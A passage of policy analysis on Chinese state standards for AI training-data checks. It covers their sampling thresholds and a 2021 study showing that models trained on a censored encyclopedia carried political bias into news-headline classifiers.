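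The same person may not both label and review items in one task. This rule separates duties more strictly than many Western companies do, and the written thresholds make the state's policy easier to see than a private company's often is. But the thresholds are looser than they sound. Up to 160 items can fail in a hand-checked sample of 4,000, and a training set of a billion documents could contain 20 million forbidden ones and still pass both checks. The tests of the finished model therefore probably affect what users see more than the data checks do.

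Evidence that state control of text can change a model predates these standards. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, published in 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained two simple language models, which learn which words have related meanings. They trained one on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and the other on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Baidu Baike model associated democracy with more negative words, and surveillance and the Communist Party with more positive ones. The researchers then used each model to build a program that classified news headlines as positive or negative. They trained both programs on the same labelled headlines, yet the programs' classifications of political headlines differed in the same direction as the models' word associations.

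That experiment isolates the effect of the text, but it compares two encyclopedias rather than data from before and after the standards. Testing today's Chinese chatbots wouldn't isolate the effect of the data rules either. A chatbot may refuse a political question because developers removed material from its training data, trained it to refuse, or added a separate filter that blocked the answer, and the standards encourage all three.
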